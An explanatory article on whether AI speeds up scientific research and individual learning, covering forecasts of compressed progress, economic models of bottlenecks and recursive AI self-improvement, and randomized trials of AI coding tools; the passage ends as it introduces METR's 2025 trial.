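# Does AI speed up research enough to bring technologies sooner, and would faster individual learning transform society?

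## What is claimed, and what it means to speed something up

Language models are AI systems that learn from large collections of text and can produce text, computer code and plans. Researchers use them to write programs, run experiments and look for proofs, and students use them as tutors. Some people hope that AI will bring new technologies, such as cures for diseases, years or decades sooner than human researchers would alone. A second hope is that people who study with AI will learn so much faster that society changes, whether or not AI speeds up research.

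The first hope depends on a chain of steps. AI makes particular tasks faster, so the researchers who do those tasks get more done, so their field advances faster, so the technologies the field is working towards arrive sooner. Any step can happen without the next. A chemist who uses AI to write up results in half the time still has to wait just as long for a reaction to finish. Much of the disagreement about AI and science comes from people using evidence about one step to draw conclusions about another.

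### A century of progress in ten years

The best-known version of the first claim comes from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he guessed that AI could give biology and medicine the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". The 5 to 10 years begin only once "powerful AI" exists. He defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks on anything a person can do through a computer, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

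Amodei does not think that such a system could do everything at once, and lists five factors that would hold it back:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace and many experiments must wait for the result of the one before
- a lack of data, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas and too few measurements to choose between them
- intrinsic complexity, since some systems are chaotic and nobody can predict them far ahead
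- constraints from humans, such as laws, clinical trial rules and habits
- physical laws

Bottlenecks are steps that AI does not speed up, so they limit how fast the whole process can go. Amodei expects them to limit progress severely at first, then less as AI finds ways around them, for instance by developing cell experiments that replace slower work on animals.

Amodei bases his tenfold figure on the claim that a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to turn it into a general gene editor. Most of these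 discoveries do not depend on one another, so many researchers could pursue them at the same time. Amodei doubts that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, because experiments and equipment have to go through a certain number of rounds and each round takes time.

The argument is suggestive, but it rests on a handful of successes seen in hindsight. The 25-year wait for CRISPR might mean that too few clever people were looking, or that biologists lacked data or equipment they needed, in which case more intelligence would have helped less.

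Clinical trials are the obvious difficulty. In 2024 Amodei argued that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so only huge studies can detect the benefit. He expected drugs with large effects to pass much faster, as the COVID vaccines did in nine months. By June 2026 his emphasis had shifted to regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that a drug candidate typically takes 7 to 8 years to pass through the American and European regulatory systems, and warned that AI would "jam or overload" them without reform. The forecast therefore depends partly on what regulators do. Its starting point has also moved a little. In June Amodei still expected powerful AI in a year or two, if current trends held. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, counting from the present rather than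 from the arrival of powerful AI.

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, make a broader claim with more arithmetic behind it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they think that AI able to substitute for human researchers would more likely than not bring a century's worth of invention in a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine everything invented between 1925 and 2025 arriving within ten years, with the first nonstop flight across the Pacific in late 1925 and the first steps on the Moon in mid-1929.

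They compare two growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The combined research effort of AI systems, on their estimate, grows at least 25-fold a year, because the computing hardware available to run them grows 2.5-fold and each unit of hardware does ten times as much work as the year before. AI's faster growth barely affects total research effort while AI contributes little, but once AI contributes as much as all human researchers together, the total starts to grow at something like the AI rate.

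Progress grows more slowly than research effort because discoveries get harder as a field uses up the easy ones, and researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other. With both effects in the model, achieving a century of progress in a decade takes about 600 times as much research effort by the end of that decade. In the conservative scenario, effort grows ten-million-fold after AI draws level with humans, which produces more than 300 years of progress in the model.

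The model's weak point is that it treats research as pure thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that experiments, laboratory equipment and physical labour would slow progress, and they assume that a further tenfold increase in effort would make up for this. If an experiment takes five years, thinking beforehand can't shorten it, though it may make the experiment unnecessary. They reply that AI could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and plan the remaining ones very carefully.

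MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that overall progress is an average, so a century's worth could come from mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields even if medicine stood still. This is a fair defence of their claim, but it changes what the claim is about. Amodei promises cures, so without new medicine his prediction would be wrong even if theirs were right.

*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, describes the same gap. It argues that people have thought hard about how good AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to build. Even if we knew that economic growth would rise tenfold, we could not tell from that when molecular nanotechnology will exist. The paper proposes choosing one technology, stating what AI can do and how much of it there is, and then estimating how long that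 AI would need to develop the technology. Epoch AI's staff so far know of one public example, a study of how fast an economy with abundant robot labour could expand its solar power.

### Learning months of material in a week

The second claim is about how fast individuals learn. In *Learning is Augmentation*, the economist Bharat Chandar recalls spending a week on the syllabus of a Stanford course on deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, and learning what would usually have taken months. Anthropic's chatbot Claude explained each concept, answered questions, and helped write small programs to try the ideas out.

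Chandar then extends the argument to society at large. AI could change learning at least as much as the spread of secondary schooling did, and it could be the biggest improvement in the technology of learning since the printing press. Chandar notes that fewer than 10% of young Americans finished secondary school in 1910. By 1940, 73% of those aged 14 to 17 were enrolled, more than four times the share a generation earlier. Chandar credits this change with rapid productivity growth and lower inequality in the decades that followed.

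Whether the claim is plausible depends on how much change it promises. A transformative event is a change to society comparable to the industrial revolution, and one common yardstick is a tenfold rise in the rate of economic growth. Mass schooling brought a smaller, though still large, gain, the kind that makes a country much richer over a generation or two while life stays recognisable. Chandar calls AI a "transformational" tool for learning, but the claim that it is "at least on par" with secondary schooling requires only a gain of this smaller size. Evidence could support that gain and still fall well short of showing a transformative event. The claim about learning also bears on the claim about research, since scientists who trained faster might reach the frontier of their field sooner.

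### Four measures of speed

People describe all of this with the word "faster", which covers at least four quantities.

*Task speedup* is how many times faster someone does a particular task with AI than without it. *Researcher uplift* is how many times faster a researcher without AI would have to work at everything to match their output with AI. *Research speedup* is how many times faster a whole field or organisation advances because of AI, taking into account computing power, equipment and staff. *Timeline compression* is how much sooner a particular technology exists or is in use. The first three are ratios, while timeline compression is measured in months or years.

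An invented example shows how much they can differ. A biologist spends half of a 40-hour week writing code to analyse data. A coding agent, meaning an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human input, does the coding five times faster and helps with nothing else. Before the agent, each project in the field took six months of work, half of it coding, and six months of waiting for cells to grow. Each project can start only when the previous one has results. The field is looking for a drug that needs four years of research and then eight years of trials and approval.

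| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task speedup, for coding | 20 hours | 4 hours | 5 times |
| Researcher uplift | 40 hours | 24 hours | 1.67 times |
| Research speedup | 12 months | 9.6 months | 1.25 times |
| Timeline compression, for the drug | 12 years | 11.2 years | 0.8 years |

The coding agent's maker could truthfully advertise a fivefold speedup, but a patient would still wait more than eleven years for the drug, about ten months less than without the agent. With other numbers, the gap between the two speedups is smaller, and it might nearly disappear in a field such as pure mathematics, where researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow.

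Percentages for time saved and for added speed are easy to confuse. If a job that took ten hours now takes eight, it takes 20% less time, but the worker is 25% faster, because they can now do one and a quarter such jobs in ten hours. A worker who is 20% faster needs eight hours and twenty minutes, which is about 17% less time. The difference between the two figures grows with the gain. A worker who needs 50% less time is twice as fast, and one who needs 80% less time is five times as fast.

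A subtler problem is that people change what they do once AI makes some tasks faster. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, illustrates this with a software engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four changes to a program, at an hour each. AI halves the time for the program changes. The same work now takes six hours, so the engineer is 33% faster on the old mix of tasks. But the engineer still works eight hours, and now produces four documents and eight program changes. That would have taken twelve hours without AI, so the engineer is 50% faster on the new mix.

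The gain in the value of the work lies between the two if people know what AI does for them and divide their time sensibly. If, for example, a day's value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of program changes, the gain is 41%. Researcher uplift measures this kind of gain. The bounds can be far apart when AI makes one task very quick, because people then take on jobs they would never have bothered to do by hand. METR's staff call these "Cadillac tasks". Someone who uses AI to build an elaborate chart in ten minutes instead of two days gets a huge task speedup, but the chart may add very little value.

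Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, distinguishes researcher uplift as used here, which means making every researcher several times faster, from having several times as many researchers. Ten people cannot always do in one month what one person does in ten months, so multiplying the number of researchers by a given factor speeds up research less than multiplying their speed by the same factor.

Kwa calculates part of the chain from real figures. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, though Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. If the figure is taken at face value and coding used to fill half of a researcher's time, Kwa gets a researcher uplift of about 2.8. Counting computing power as a second input to research lowers the research speedup to about 1.8. Others at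 METR dispute the assumptions, but most changes to them would still leave a drop from eight to less than two.

For a whole field, METR (2025) describes a threefold acceleration in AI development as one in which progress that took a year between 2018 and 2024 would take four months. This definition counts progress from any cause, including more spending on computers, so the acceleration would be a research speedup only to the extent that AI caused it.

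### Ways of finding out

A *randomized trial* assigns people or tasks at random to AI or no AI. With enough people or tasks, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, so a difference in results can be attributed to the AI. This is the best way to measure a task speedup. It is much harder to use further along the chain, because nobody can assign half of the world's chemists to work without AI for ten years.

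An *observational study* compares people who chose to use AI with people who did not, or the same people before and after they started using it. It can cover millions of users and many years. Its persistent weakness is the *selection effect*, a distortion that occurs when the people or tasks studied differ from those left out. For example, people eager to use AI may already have been more productive.

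Selection bias can affect trials too. METR (2026) found that more and more software developers were refusing to join a trial because they did not want to work without AI. If the developers who refused were the ones AI helps most, the trial's estimate of the speedup is too low.

In a *survey*, people report what they think AI does for them. Surveys are quick and can cover things that no one has measured, but the answers depend heavily on the question. When METR (2026) surveyed engineers and researchers, the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimates of the change in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. People can also mistake a slowdown for a speedup. In an earlier METR trial that Kwa recounts, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

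A *case report* describes one event in detail, such as a single proof, a single drug, or Chandar's week with the Stanford syllabus. It shows that something can happen, and often how, but not how frequently the same thing fails, and people seldom write up the failures.

Researchers usually report the results of tutoring trials in *standard deviations* (SD), a measure of how spread out a group's scores are. Suppose students average 500 points on a test with an SD of 100. A gain of 0.2 SD is then 20 points, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to above about 58% of it. The unit lets researchers compare tests with different scales, though the same 20 points is a larger gain in SDs when a group's scores are closer together. A gain in SDs measures how much more students learned by a certain date. To convert it to a difference in speed, researchers need to know how long students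 would ordinarily take to gain the same amount.

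## Models of how faster tasks lead to earlier technologies

A few formulas calculate how much a faster task speeds up a researcher and a field, and how much sooner a technology arrives as a result. They take the amount AI helps as given and can't measure it. They also explain why people who agree about what coding agents can do still disagree about what will follow.

### Amdahl's law

The simplest formula comes from computer science, where engineers use it to work out how much faster a program will run if they speed up one part of it. Suppose a project takes a year, a fraction p of that year goes on coding, and AI makes coding g times faster. The other work still takes 1 − p of a year, and the coding now takes p/g. So

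speedup of the whole = 1 / (1 − p + p/g)

Under Amdahl's law, the share of a project spent on other tasks limits how much speeding up one task can speed up the whole. If coding takes up half of a one-year project and becomes 10 times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of a year, which makes it 1.8 times faster. Even if coding were instant, the other work would still take half a year, so the project could be at most twice as fast.

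Making a coding agent faster therefore soon adds little. Going from 10 times faster to 100 times faster raises the whole project's speedup only from 1.82 to 1.98. Speeding up a larger share of the work helps far more. If an agent does 90% of the work 10 times faster, the project goes 5.3 times faster.

### Complements and substitutes

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs coding and other work in the same proportions as before, but researchers can often change those proportions. When analysis becomes faster, a biologist might get more out of old data and run fewer experiments.

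Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes, like butter and margarine, if σ is above 1. Kwa compares strong complements to left and right shoes, since a second left shoe is useless without a second right one.

The usual way to write this down is the constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, production function. If a is the amount of coding and b the amount of everything else, then

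output = (p × a^ρ + (1 − p) × b^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Researchers who always divide their time so as to get the most done will then gain

speedup of the whole = (p × g^(σ−1) + 1 − p)^(1/(σ−1))

Setting σ to 0 gives Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches g^p, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case. The table shows the results when coding originally accounted for half the time.

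| Elasticity of substitution | Speedup if coding is 10 times faster | Speedup if coding is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 2.3 | 4 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | no limit |
| 2 (substitutes) | 5.5 | no limit |

The same coding agent can make a researcher between 1.8 and 5.5 times as fast. The speedup has a ceiling whenever tasks are complements, meaning their elasticity of substitution is below 1, and no ceiling otherwise.

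### The returns to intelligence in a whole field

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) applies this reasoning to entire fields. In his model, research consists of many tasks. Machines, which include microscopes, telescopes and particle accelerators as well as AI, do some of them, and people do the rest. A laboratory spends a fixed budget in whatever way brings the fastest progress. How much AI speeds up the field depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are, which is another way of expressing the elasticity of substitution.

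If machines become g times as productive at the tasks they already do, the pace of the field is multiplied by

(s × g^(σ−1) + 1 − s)^(1/(σ−1))

where s is the share of the budget that goes on machines. This is the earlier formula with money in place of time. In his main example Jones sets s to a third, since wages make up about two thirds of research spending, and σ to 0.5. Infinitely productive machines would then make the field only 2.25 times as fast. Even that is generous, because a cleverer AI does not improve a telescope. If AI can do only half of the machines' tasks, the ceiling falls to 1.44.

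Jones takes the phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" from Amodei, who used it to ask how much being smarter helps with a given task. In the model, the return to a small improvement is s, the share of the laboratory's budget spent on machines. If that share is a third, making the machines 1% more productive makes the field about 0.33% faster. The return shrinks as the machines improve, because the laboratory has to spend a growing share of its budget on the tasks that only people can do.

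The ceiling rises much more when AI takes over human tasks. With the same numbers, if AI leaves people a fraction h of the tasks they do today, the ceiling is 2.25/h². It is 4 if AI takes over a quarter of their tasks and 225 if AI takes over 90%. Jones counts AI as transformative if it makes progress ten times faster, which would require AI to take over about half of human research tasks, however well it did them.

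Drug design has strong bottlenecks. Researchers have to find the mutation behind a cancer, work out the structure and behaviour of the protein involved, find a compound that disrupts it without bad side effects, and test the compound in cells, animals and people. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, made one step far faster, but Jones argues that this alone does little to speed up the whole process. As an invented example, if finding protein shapes used to take 5% of the budget, making it free would speed up the field by 11%. In pure mathematics, where nearly every task is thinking, the same formula allows enormous gains.

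The ceilings depend heavily on the elasticity of 0.5, and the evidence for that figure is indirect. Jones and a co-author had earlier estimated a median of about 0.5 across several hundred scientific and technological fields, but they compared teams of different people rather than laboratories with different machines. Jones also points to economics, where a computer does in a minute a calculation that would take a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding has not improved at anything like that rate.

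The elasticity of substitution explains much of the gap between Jones's results and those of MacAskill and Moorhouse. When MacAskill and Moorhouse add physical inputs to their model in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they use nearly the same split of spending as Jones, 70% on labour and 30% on everything else, but assume an elasticity of 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case). A thousandfold increase in thinking then raises research effort about 126-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5 and no extra physical inputs, research effort could rise at most 3.3-fold, however much thinking increased.

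### From eight times the code to a research speedup

Kwa applies the formulas to AI companies using a measured number, the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merged. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half of their time coding, that a line of code is worth as much as before, and that AI helps with nothing else. In the Cobb-Douglas case, researchers still spend half of their time coding however fast it becomes. Code output is 8 times as high and other output is unchanged, so total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 = 2.83, which is the researcher uplift.

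Amdahl's law doesn't fit the records, which show an eightfold rise in code. If coding takes half of researchers' time and becomes eight times faster, the law gives an overall speedup of only 1.8 times. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers could use at most twice as much code as before, because even instant coding would only double their time for other work. The eightfold rise means either that code can partly replace other work or that much of the new code is not worth having.

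Kwa's estimate of the uplift barely changes with the elasticity. An elasticity of 0.5 implies that researchers have become 23 times faster at coding and cut it to 17% of their time, for an uplift of 2.75. With an elasticity of 2, they are only 4.8 times faster but spend 83% of their time coding, for an uplift of 2.91. This stability is partly a coincidence, because the effect of the elasticity cancels out when code output rises about 7.4 times, close to the eightfold rise Kwa uses. The estimate changes more, to between 2.3 and 2.7, if AI speeds up routine code more than important code.

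The weak point of this estimate is its assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's trial from early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote an estimated 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines. Dividing Anthropic's figure of 8 by the central estimate of 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code and lowers the uplift to around 2. Kwa replies that Anthropic's figure rose from 2.5 at the end of 2025 to 5.8 and then 8 over the next two quarters. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, so wordiness can't explain most of the later rise.

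Researchers may also ask for code they would never have written by hand, such as code to draw a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. Kwa replies that the CES formula already allows for extra code being worth less. Such code should also have a minimum value. If AI makes researchers 25 times faster at writing it, they will bother only if it is worth at least 1/25 as much as core code that would have taken the same time by hand.

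That reply works only if researchers spend their time sensibly, and they may not. Writing code with AI is fun, and people can misjudge whether it helps, as the developers in METR's study did when AI slowed them down. Kwa attributes that misjudgement partly to inexperience with AI, whereas Anthropic's staff are experienced with it. But Kwa accepts that some of the extra coding may be for pleasure and that the problem probably grows as AI improves.

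Kwa settles on an uplift of about 2.5. Nate Rush, a colleague who commented on a draft, thinks a few modest corrections would undo the argument. If AI writes 1.5 times as many lines for the same job and about half of the code has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times than 8, and Kwa's formula gives an uplift of 1.6. The estimate could also be too low, since AI surely helps with some work besides coding. If it made that work 1.3 times faster, the original uplift of 2.83 would become 3.22.

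Getting from researchers to research takes another step, because AI companies need computing power for experiments as well as people. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, sets out a rule of thumb in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is one of Anthropic's models). He guesses that the pace of algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in how well AI companies use a given amount of computing power, is proportional to

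labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If researchers work 2.83 times as fast with no extra computing power, algorithmic progress is 2.83^0.55 = 1.77 times as fast. Greenblatt also finds labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would make progress 1.4 and 2.1 times as fast, respectively.

He estimates that algorithms account for about two thirds of AI progress. The rest comes from training models with more computing power, which faster researchers don't directly speed up. Overall progress is then ⅔ × 1.77 + ⅓ = 1.5 times as fast. Greenblatt's own guess in April 2026 was that AI made Anthropic's staff only about 1.55 times as fast. With that figure, the same steps make overall progress 1.2 times as fast.

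### Harder ideas and the feedback loop

These figures all describe the pace just after AI arrives. Whether that pace lasts depends on how quickly a field uses up its easier ideas. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that across a range of industries, products and firms, research effort rose substantially while each researcher's contribution to growth fell sharply. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Keeping up that doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

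In such a field, a one-off boost from AI speeds up progress only temporarily, because researchers reach the harder problems sooner and slow down again. The field stays ahead of where it would have been, but its growth rate gradually returns to its earlier level.

AI research might escape this, because its product can do the research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the standard model. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and L the amount of research labour. Then

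rate of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and the exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find.

If AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Replacing L with A and dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises over time if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 19% less time than the one before, and if the two values are swapped, each takes 23% longer.

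This kind of growth can continue even as ideas get harder to find. Chips went through roughly twenty doublings while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each doubling needed only about 15% more researchers than the last. If chips could have done the research themselves, each doubling would have added far more labour than that. But chip-makers also need increasingly expensive factories, which extra researchers don't supply.

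In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate whether the loop in which better AI speeds up AI research is strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. In the past, 1% more research effort has raised efficiency by about 1%. Adding 6.5 points to the index takes about 2.7 times the efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, each point must therefore make AI research about 15% (1/6.5) more productive.

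The actual figure is lower. Anthropic's best models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Even if AI made the company's researchers four times as productive over that period, as they reported in a survey, their productivity rose by an average of 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes researchers' productivity, not the speed of research as a whole. With Greenblatt's exponent, it implies that research sped up by a factor of 2.15, or about 5% per point. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest points may have added more than the first. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

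The kind of improvement in AI matters as well as its size. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency, which provides more AI labour from the same computing power, from capability, which reduces the share of research tasks that only humans can do. The tasks in the model are complements, so the human tasks limit what extra AI labour can achieve, and greater capability raises that limit. In Jones's formula, with an elasticity of 0.5, halving the human share makes the limit four times as high.

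Ord adds a limit that smooth equations leave out, which is that every turn of the loop takes time, because someone or something has to design, train and test the next AI system or build the next chip. In one old thought experiment, AI doubles the speed of computers in two years. The faster computers then do the next doubling in one year, the next in six months, and so on, so their speed becomes infinite after four years. If no turn of the loop can take less than three months, only five doublings fit into the four years, and computers end up 32 times as fast. Growth can still be extremely rapid, but its speed depends on how short the slowest step can become.

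Researchers can expect a strong feedback loop without expecting it to compress decades of progress into months. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that, if software alone caused a runaway acceleration, there would be about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress happening in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress happening in that time.

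### The dispute over computing power

Greenblatt's rule of thumb combines computing power and labour in a Cobb-Douglas function, in which enough fast researchers could make up for any shortage of chips. Others think that every promising idea eventually needs a large experiment, so the supply of chips limits how fast research can go.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by buying far more of it per employee, that suggests the two are substitutes. Using figures from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58. They consider a runaway acceleration without extra chips at least possible if this estimate is right.

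They got the opposite result when they counted experiments close to the size of companies' best models instead of raw computing power. Companies may need experiments of that size, and each one has become more expensive relative to wages because the models have grown so fast. This change gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra labour would be useless without extra experiments, and a runaway acceleration would be possible only if ideas got easier to find as the field advanced.

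Neither estimate deserves much weight. Both come from 27 yearly observations of four companies. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's computing power for research stayed at a third of what it used for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two figures may define research differently, but they show how little outsiders know about the split between research and training, and the result depends on that split.

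Complementary research inputs also don't have to limit progress tightly. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers an elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power of about 0.83, at which unlimited superintelligent labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast. At an elasticity of 0.5, it would at most double the speed. Both figures assume that labour and computing power are equally important and that the amount of computing power is fixed.

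In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine an AI company with the same computing power but fewer staff and much less time to think. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make far less progress should expect a company with a huge, fast AI workforce to make far more. The argument counters the view that labour hardly matters, but a person can accept its premise and still reject its conclusion. If labour and computing power are complements, slowing researchers down changes progress by a larger factor than speeding them up. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights, making researchers ten times slower cuts progress to 18% of its former pace, while making them ten times faster raises it only 1.8-fold.

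Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured progress in software may come from a handful of innovations that help mainly in very large training runs. If so, even very clever researchers would struggle to find more of them with small experiments.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on weaker data than most people realise. A company could settle much of the debate by randomly assigning its teams different amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their results. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper method of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

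The disputed elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power matters much less for present speedups than for future ones. If the two inputs are equally important and computing power is fixed, researchers who work 2.83 times as fast speed up research 1.5-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, 1.7-fold at 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case) and 1.8-fold at 2.58. If they worked 100 times as fast, research would speed up 2-fold, 10-fold and 35-fold respectively.

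### From speeds to dates

Predicting when a technology will arrive requires estimates of both the research speedup and the remaining work. Suppose a technology is ten years away at today's pace. If the pace doubles now and stays doubled, the technology arrives in five years. If the pace doubles after four years, the remaining six years of work take three, so it arrives in seven.

AI is more likely to speed up research gradually. Suppose the pace starts at today's level and doubles every two years. After t years, researchers have done

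(2 / ln 2) × (2^(t/2) − 1)

years' worth of work at today's pace, where ln 2 is about 0.69. This reaches ten when t is about 4.3. The gradual speedup beats the sudden one here because the pace passes twice today's level after two years and keeps rising. For a technology that is nearly ready, the order is reversed.

| Distance at today's pace | Pace doubles at once | Pace doubles every two years |
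|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 year | 1.5 years |
| 10 years | 5 years | 4.3 years |
| 50 years | 25 years | 8.4 years |
| 100 years | 50 years | 10.3 years |

The last row roughly matches the claim of a century of progress in a decade. The doubling has to continue for the whole decade, though no sudden leap is needed, and by the end research moves 36 times as fast as today. With Jones's numbers, a 36-fold speedup requires AI to take over at least three quarters of the research tasks that people now do.

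The table also applies the same speedup to all the remaining work. Many technologies have to pass through stages one after another, and AI may speed up only some of those stages. A drug that needs five years of design and seven years of trials takes twelve years. If design alone goes five times faster, the total is 1 + 7 = 8 years, a timeline compression of four years. Any further improvement in design could then save at most one more year, while shortening the trials by 30% would save more than two. If design got only the 1.77-fold speedup from Kwa's calculation, the drug would take 9.8 years.

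A fixed delay like this affects the date of the first drug more than the number of drugs that follow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that lags of a few years would postpone a century of progress in a decade but not prevent it. If a drug takes five years to design and seven to test, designing drugs five times as fast brings the first ones to patients after eight years instead of twelve. New drugs then arrive at five times the old rate, provided hospitals and regulators can run five times as many trials at once. The rate also falls short of this when each project has to wait for the results of the previous one, because the delay then repeats with every project.

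## Experiments on programming speed

The speedup in coding is an input to the formulas in the previous section. Several teams have measured it in randomized trials, mostly with tools much weaker than today's coding agents. The results range from programmers working more than twice as fast with AI to working more slowly with it.

### The early trials

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early experiment in the spring of 2022, described in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. They hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple HTTP server, a program that delivers web pages. Half of them, picked at random, could use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. The task was complete once the server passed twelve automatic tests, and pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. Programmers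 with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it, which is a task speedup of 2.3.

The figure is imprecise. Only 35 people in each group finished the task, and the 95% confidence interval, meaning the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 21% to 89% less time. A basic HTTP server is also a standard exercise, so Copilot's training data probably included many like it. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. The figure became famous, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, notes that every later study of a broader group of developers found a smaller effect.

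Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied ordinary work rather than a set task, combining trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. In 2022 and 2023 these firms gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers weeks or months before the rest. The researchers counted pull requests, which are packages of changes submitted for colleagues to review. Developers who took up Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

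Copilot's effect was hard to measure cleanly in real workplaces. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminders months later raised the share to 42.5%. Soon afterwards the control group began asking for Copilot, and Microsoft ended the trial early. Across the three firms, 30% to 40% of developers never tried the tool. The 26% estimate therefore applies to people who adopted Copilot because their firm offered it, and others might have gained more or less.

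The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was clearly different from zero. Accenture had abandoned another trial after layoffs affected 42% of its participants. Including the rough data from that trial lowers the average gain to 21%. The evidence on code quality is mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved more of the code from Copilot users, but at Accenture a smaller share of Copilot users' attempts to turn code into a working program succeeded.

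In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) at Google used a more realistic set task. In the summer of 2024, they asked 96 Google engineers to add a service that records messages from a product, starting from ten files of existing code. Engineers who could use three AI features took 96 minutes on average, while the others took 114. After adjusting for seniority and how much each engineer normally coded, the researchers estimated that AI cut the time by 21%. The interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so the adjusted result is also consistent with AI having no effect.

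Completing 26% more tasks in the same hours means spending about 21% less time on each, so the Google estimate and the three-firm estimate are almost identical. With confidence intervals this wide, the close match is partly luck. Less experienced developers benefited more from Copilot in both Peng's and Cui's studies, whereas senior engineers seemed to benefit more in Google's, though that result was not statistically significant.

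### METR's 2025 trial

Counting pull requests can mislead because developers can split the same work into smaller pieces. Counting lines of code can also mislead because AI can write wordy code. METR avoided both problems by having developers define their tasks before anyone knew which ones would allow AI.

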